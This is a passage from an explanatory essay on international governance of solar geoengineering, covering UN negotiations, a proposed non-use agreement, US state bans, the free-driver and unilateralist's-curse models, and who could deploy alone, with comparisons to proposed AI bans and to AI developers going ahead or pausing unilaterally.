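Switzerland tried again in 2024 with Guinea, Senegal, Monaco, Georgia and Israel. Many more countries joined the debate this time. According to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*, most wanted a very different outcome from the one the United States sought. The African states asked that the resolution recognise calls for a moratorium. Djibouti, speaking for them, warned of "severe and maybe even existential risks to Africa and to the world" and argued that the technology would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

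Yet the African Group was open to studying the subject. It proposed a scientific group with balanced membership from each region, and wanted the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to lead. It distrusted an assessment run by the countries that already did the research. Negotiators kept cutting the text until it contained only an African proposal for UNEP to report on options for a public store of information. They could not agree on that either, and the sponsors withdrew the text. Delegates were still arguing over which institutions should take part, whether to look at benefits as well as risks, and whether to include social science.

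The talks failed over a database because both sides expected the resolution's wording to matter later. An official comparison of benefits and risks would imply that solar geoengineering was a possible policy, while a reference to non-use would imply that it was something to prevent. The Assembly normally decides by consensus, so either side could block the other, and both could accept having no resolution.

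No country proposed a resolution at the next session, in December 2025. The African Group instead began talks on the sidelines about an agreement among willing countries, according to the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group cited in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (2025). Such an agreement would not need US consent, but it would not bind the US either.

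### The non-use agreement

The proposal those talks concern dates from 2022, when a group of mostly European scholars published an article and an open letter. They want governments to commit to five things:

- no public funding for developing solar geoengineering;
- no outdoor experiments;
- no patents;
- no deployment, even of technology that others have developed;
- no support for making it a policy option in international bodies, which in the original version included assessments by the IPCC.

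The campaign would turn most of the informal barriers that Heninger credits with preventing SAI into formal promises. It would cut off funding, field data and the IPCC's attention separately, so if one barrier failed, the others could still hold. Unlike the CBD decision, the campaign's proposal sets no conditions for lifting the restrictions. This is because the campaigners' main belief is that the present international system could never govern solar geoengineering fairly, whatever researchers learn about it.

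More than 600 academics now support an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Africa's environment ministers endorsed the idea in August 2023, and the European Parliament mentioned it in a resolution that November. At the 2024 UN Environment Assembly, African countries, Brazil, Pakistan and Fiji supported it, and the United States opposed it.

Critics object most to the last commitment. If international bodies may not assess solar geoengineering, governments will know less about it when they have to respond to someone who wants to use it. This would most affect countries with few researchers, including many whose ministers back the proposal. They would have to rely on whatever scientists in a few rich countries, or a company selling the technology, chose to publish.

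Other critics would prefer governments to declare only that deployment is premature. Many people who favour research could support this, so it might attract far more countries and leave would-be deployers more isolated. Supporters of non-use reply that such a declaration would come too late, because research builds up companies, careers and budgets that add to the pressure for deployment. The tens of millions of euros invested in Stardust suggest that this worry is reasonable. But deployment is the step that could go badly wrong for everyone, and a narrow norm backed by the United States and China would probably restrain it more than a broad one without them.

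On 12 May 2026, UNEP published a working paper concluding that solar geoengineering is not "a viable climate response". This conclusion supported the campaign, but UNEP also recommended more research, including field experiments under international supervision, arguing that "precaution does not mean paralysis".

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues (2026) replied for the campaign in *Precaution Means Non-Use*, arguing that UNEP's own evidence supports the opposite conclusion. UNEP acknowledges that models assume a well-run, globally coordinated programme and that small field tests cannot reveal how the whole climate would respond. They say the worst dangers are political, and that no experiment will show who should control the temperature or what the people harmed could do about it.

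They also argue that, legally, precaution puts the burden on developers to show that a technology is safe and governable, and they cite a 2025 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. In their view, the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions and cannot justify taking risks with SAI.

They are right that better models won't settle who controls the global temperature. But some of the risks they list, such as uneven regional effects, are partly physical, and research could show them to be larger or smaller than now thought. The legal argument is weaker. The court's opinion was advisory and concerned climate change generally, and precaution gives a clear answer only if the alternative to SAI is reasonably safe. Someone who expects emissions to fall quickly can assume it is, but someone who expects three degrees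 of warming is choosing between two dangers and can't use the burden of proof to determine which is worse.

Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues name the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as one precedent. It shows that most countries may join a ban even if the largest military powers do not. Such a ban can also weaken, as this one did when five European countries that border Russia began leaving it in 2025 because they decided they might need mines.

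### Bans in Tennessee and Florida

In 2024, Tennessee became the first American state to make it a crime to release chemicals or equipment into the air in order to affect the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida followed in 2025, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Legislators in 19 states introduced similar bills in early 2025, according to Jinnah and Dove.

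Jinnah and Dove trace these bills to the "chemtrail" theory, the false belief that the white trails behind jets are evidence that the government or someone else is already spraying harmful substances. The bills name SAI, but many also cover cloud seeding, an old technique for producing rain. Nobody knows yet how the bills will affect legitimate research.

These laws are much stricter than anything the UN has produced. To enforce its law, Florida requires public airports to report aircraft fitted with weather-modification equipment and lets residents report suspected spraying to the state. Although a state can keep a research team out, it cannot block particles released over another country, which spread around the world. The laws also show that a ban can win votes for reasons that have little to do with the actual risks. Scientists who oppose SAI may welcome the result, but they have little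 control over a coalition that believes the spraying has already begun.

### How proposed AI bans compare

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not passed. As *Reason* magazine reported in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The British government prefers diplomacy. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

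Unlike the CBD decision, the Sanders–Casar bill would be binding and would apply in the country where the leading AI companies are based. But a binding law needs much more precise definitions. The CBD's members could settle for a rough, provisional definition of geoengineering because their decision carries no criminal penalties. *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and companies facing prosecution would contest the wording of its list of precursor traits. The bill also could not bind developers in China.

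The compact could include both China and the United States, since both belong to the G20. However, G20 declarations are not binding, so at first the compact would probably be more like the CBD decision than a treaty. Supporters might hope to make it binding later, but the London Protocol amendment shows how long that can take even after governments have agreed on the text.

Some AI campaigners have proposed conditions for lifting a ban that are almost the same as the CBD's. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Neither the statement nor the CBD names anyone to decide whether its conditions have been met. For geoengineering, the result has been an indefinite suspension, which governments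 could easily accept because few of them wanted to deploy. AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake and would press for a ruling. A new federal department could make the decision, but the companies would then lobby the department.

Research is harder to exempt from a ban in AI than in solar geoengineering. Two kilograms of dust cannot cool the planet, so governments can allow small tests of SAI and still prohibit large-scale deployment. A small AI experiment may produce a better training method that makes every large system cheaper to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning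 AI that builds better AI. That ban would prohibit the research itself, so an exemption like the CBD's would leave little of it.

Compliance would also be harder to check for AI. The CBD relied on governments to report on themselves, and few did, but this mattered less because an SAI programme big enough to change the climate would need thousands of flights a year, and satellites would detect the particles. Satellites can also spot a data centre, but they can't show what its computers are training. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors track AI chips and verify what their owners use them for. That would require companies and governments to open some of their most closely guarded facilities to foreigners, including rivals.

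## Whether one actor could go ahead alone

The rules now in force would not stop a government determined to cool the planet, and many governments could afford to try. Gernot Wagner (2021), in *Geoengineering the Gamble*, counts around 35 countries with military budgets of at least $5 billion a year, about what the early years of a stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) programme might cost. *New Scientist* invited nearly 800 contributors to the latest IPCC report to take a survey, and 120 replied. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2025) reported that 66% of those who replied expected attempts to dim the sun by 2100 if emissions continue, and about half feared that a state, a company or a billionaire would act alone. Since most of those invited did not reply, people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

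### The free driver

Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, pointed out that SAI has nearly the opposite problem. It is so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling can provide it alone, and everyone else has to live with the result. Weitzman called that country the free driver.

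In Weitzman's model, each country prefers a certain amount of cooling and loses more the further the actual amount is from it. A degree too much does more harm than a degree too little, because overdoing SAI is probably more dangerous. The model assumes that cooling costs nothing and that no country can undo another's cooling. Any country that wants more cooling therefore adds it, and the total ends up at the highest level any country prefers.

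Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 °C of cooling. Overshooting has a weight of 0.7 and undershooting a weight of 0.3, and the total loss at each level of cooling is the sum of all five countries' losses.

| Cooling (°C) | Countries wanting more | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.96 |

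The free driver cools the world by 1.0 °C, which makes the total loss three times what it would be with no geoengineering. The best level of cooling is 0.2 °C.

Weitzman proved that countries can reach the best level of cooling by voting if the majority needed to increase cooling equals the weight on overshooting, here 70%. Four of the five countries (80%) would vote to go from 0 to 0.2 °C, which is enough, but only three (60%) would vote to continue to 0.4 °C. Reducing the cooling takes 30% of the votes, and the one country that wants none has only 20%. The rule works because a little more cooling harms each country that already has too much by 0.7 and benefits each that has too little by 0.3, so the total benefit exceeds the total harm only if more than 70% of the countries want more.

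Weitzman suggested that real-world decisions require a three-quarters majority in a global assembly with votes in proportion to population, but admitted that the proposal was almost certainly naive. Countries have rarely let an international vote bind them. The proof also requires every country to weigh overshooting against undershooting in the same way. The country that wants 1.0 °C would have to accept losing the vote, even though it could ignore the result.

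Abatayo and colleagues (2020) tested Weitzman's free-driver prediction with a laboratory game in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*. Participants played countries that wanted different amounts of cooling. As predicted, they produced more cooling than was best for the group. When players could also cancel one another's cooling, outcomes were worse, with heavy losses and very unequal earnings, and larger groups did worse than pairs.

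Theoretical work gives slightly more reason for hope about cancelling another country's cooling. In a game described on an LSE blog, countries first decide whether to sign a treaty, and those that don't sign then set the temperature as they like. If countries can warm the planet as well as cool it, they end up in either an arms race or an agreement to abstain, depending on how much they disagree about the best temperature.

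Other countries could also try to reduce how much cooling the free driver wants. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues show that if the free driver's cooling would harm other countries enough, those countries have a reason to cut their own emissions further, the reverse of moral hazard. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) suggests that a vulnerable country's credible threat to act alone could instead lead others to organise a joint deployment first.

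### Honest mistakes

A harmful project can go ahead even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries care only about the common good, and each can cool the planet with sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one decides the opposite and starts. In this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic country decides for everybody, and the most optimistic estimate in a group is usually too high.

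Suppose that each of N actors estimates the value of a harmful project, with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that any one of them wrongly gets a positive estimate, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the project's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project's value to be positive. The chance that the project goes ahead is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four and 82% with ten.

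The formula exaggerates the danger if the actors tend to make the same mistakes. Governments considering SAI would rely on many of the same climate models. If their errors were identical, ten governments would be no more likely to start a harmful programme than one, and P would stay at 16%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The actors can pool their evidence, or defer to a law or a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a single actor should proceed if its estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should proceed only if its estimate is at least 1.

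One objection to the principle of conformity is that it would have prevented some valuable acts of dissent. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it would be wrong to leak them, so under the principle, it seems Daniel Ellsberg should not have done so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember dissenters who were right than those who did damage. They also accept that the curse can be useful where people are already too deferential.

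That concession matters for solar geoengineering, where scientists were under strong pressure not to publish. Crutzen published his 2006 essay although some colleagues opposed it, and whether he was wrong to do so depends on whether the research has been worthwhile. The curse also applies in reverse, when any one actor can block something. At the UN Environment Assembly, a few determined delegations can block even a report, and under the principle they should sometimes give way.

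Better information can correct a mistake, but it won't restrain a free driver that already knows what it wants. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly approach geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic edge, and if so, pooling evidence will not be enough to restrain them.

### Who could defy the rest of the world

Both models assume that whoever decides to go ahead can do so. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) ask who could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050. This would take between 1 and 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year and perhaps several hundred specially designed aircraft, flying from bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. They name ten countries whose aerospace companies could build the fleet: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, India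 and Brazil. A billionaire could not simply order the planes, because these companies depend on government business and would not build them against their governments' wishes.

Fewer than ten countries may be able to go ahead alone. On Horton and colleagues' lists of leading manufacturers, Brazil, Canada and India make airframes but not engines, while Britain and Japan make engines but not airframes. Only the other five make both, so half of the ten would need help from abroad.

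A country would also have to withstand pressure from others, and Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could do so against strong opposition. They take India as an example. China could cut off ingredients that India's drug industry needs. India's armed forces rely on Russian spare parts, and Russia increasingly relies on China. Both superpowers could also attack India's computer networks. Horton and colleagues say nobody can predict what would happen if the United States and China disagreed about SAI, and they worry that the dispute could contribute to a war.

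The 1963 test ban is a less reassuring precedent than they suggest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that year to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and every nuclear-armed state eventually stopped. But China exploded its first bomb above ground the following year and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. France announced a switch to underground testing only in 1974, and then had secret American help. Two countries therefore defied both superpowers for more than a decade. An SAI programme would probably be easier to stop than a bomb test, though, because its planes would have to keep flying for years.

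The scenario is also extreme, as Horton and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not recommend it. It would cool the planet by about half a degree per decade, more than twice as fast as the planet is now warming. A country could instead start with a programme large enough to change the stratosphere measurably but small enough that it could deny harming its neighbours. All ten countries could do this, and perhaps others. The United States and China, neither of which has an official position on solar geoengineering, might not try very hard to stop it. Once it began, governments would be arguing about whether to end an existing programme.

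A cheaper method could let many more actors go ahead alone. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) proposes pumping material up a hose held by balloons, an idea similar to the SPICE team's, and estimates that initial development would cost tens of millions of dollars. Most governments and hundreds of companies could afford that. One group could also develop the hose and leave others to use it, which would reduce the risk of retaliation. But nobody has built such a hose, and a fixed installation would be easy to find and attack.

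Small balloons are available now. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* describes a scenario in which activists fill them with a few kilograms of sulfur dioxide each, using hobby kits that start at $25. If each balloon carried four kilograms of sulfur dioxide, which contains two kilograms of sulfur, it would take about 500 million launches a year to deliver the million tonnes of sulfur at the bottom of Crutzen's range. Harvard's Salata Institute, in *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026), reported a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. That seems right for large-scale cooling, but an actor can cause political trouble with far less.

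### Private ventures that did not wait

The largest unauthorised attempt to alter the climate so far used ocean fertilisation rather than solar geoengineering. In July 2012, the Californian businessman Russ George and a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate in the Pacific, west of the Haida Gwaii islands. They wanted to feed plankton, which would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, and they hoped to sell carbon credits. The village provided about C$2.5 million.

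*The Guardian* publicized the release three months later and reported a plankton bloom of as much as 10,000 square kilometres. By then no government could reverse it. Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013, and the company parted with George. The small venture had got around every existing rule, but it also turned governments against further attempts, and they adopted the London Protocol amendment.

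Make Sunsets used far less material. In 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman launched two balloons in Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide. He had no instruments to check whether they reached the stratosphere. The company began selling "cooling credits" at $10 a gram. In January 2023, Mexico's environment ministry announced it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada, and in April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them. The balloons had no measurable effect on the climate, but they led a national government to announce a ban. The company's move also showed that a ban in one country does little to stop a company that can launch from another.

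Stardust, which raised tens of millions of euros in 2025, is more serious because it is developing a product that could work at scale. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) reported that the company published details of its system in May 2026. The system would release particles half a micron across at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. Stardust has also published *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which covers the technical side of coordinating SAI among several states.

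Stardust says that governments should decide whether to deploy and that it would take part only under their control. Make Sunsets, by contrast, acted without asking anyone. Stardust's position also fits Horton and colleagues' view that a private company can't cool the planet against its government's wishes. But to succeed, Stardust needs only a government willing to buy, not the world's permission. A country that could not have developed particles, sprayers and monitoring by itself might be able to buy them, which would weaken one of the limits on who can act.

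### When one AI developer acts or pauses alone

Few companies can build the most capable AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, whereas a country that wanted its own SAI fleet would need a decade or more. The number of AI developers able to build a particular dangerous system could therefore grow quickly after the first one does. At the 16% error rate used above, the chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead is 40% with three developers and 82% with ten.

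The free-driver model fits AI less well because one company's progress can push others to go further. Once a country has cooled the planet by 1 °C, countries that wanted less cooling have no reason to add more, so cooling stops at the level preferred by the country that wants the most. When an AI company releases a better model, its rivals may lose customers unless they improve theirs, and this competition has no obvious stopping point.

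Other actors would also find a lone AI project harder to notice in time than a lone geoengineering project, because a company can train a model and use it internally for months before announcing it. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Nobody can recall those copies, whereas the particles from stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) fall out of the air within a year or two.

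Governments are better able than rival companies to stop an AI developer. The leading developers work in the United States and China, which could restrict them by law, much as a government could stop its aerospace companies from building an SAI fleet. These two countries are therefore probably decisive for AI, as Horton and colleagues consider them to be for solar geoengineering, and neither can easily force the other to stop.

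A developer that pauses alone has less influence than one that goes ahead alone. In the five-country example, if the country that wants 1.0 °C of cooling drops out, the cooling falls only to 0.6 °C, because the next country still wants that much. If any other country drops out, the amount of cooling stays the same. Likewise, a leading AI company that pauses may delay a dangerous capability only until the next company reaches it, and a company further behind may not delay it at all. A pause could still help if it took some pressure off rivals or persuaded a government to act.

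In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November, The Next Web reported on a statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that described Anthropic as unsafe. The organisers cited the dropped commitments among their reasons. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development.

Anthropic could fairly answer that a pause by one company would gain little time. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them would pause.

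Each company could instead promise to pause if the others do, but American competition law may make this difficult. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

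The lawsuit threatens a joint decision by companies to stop, but not every remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, because companies can publish evidence about risks without agreeing to hold back products. Countries negotiating a limit on SAI do not face this obstacle, and a government could order all the AI developers in its territory to pause without needing them to agree.
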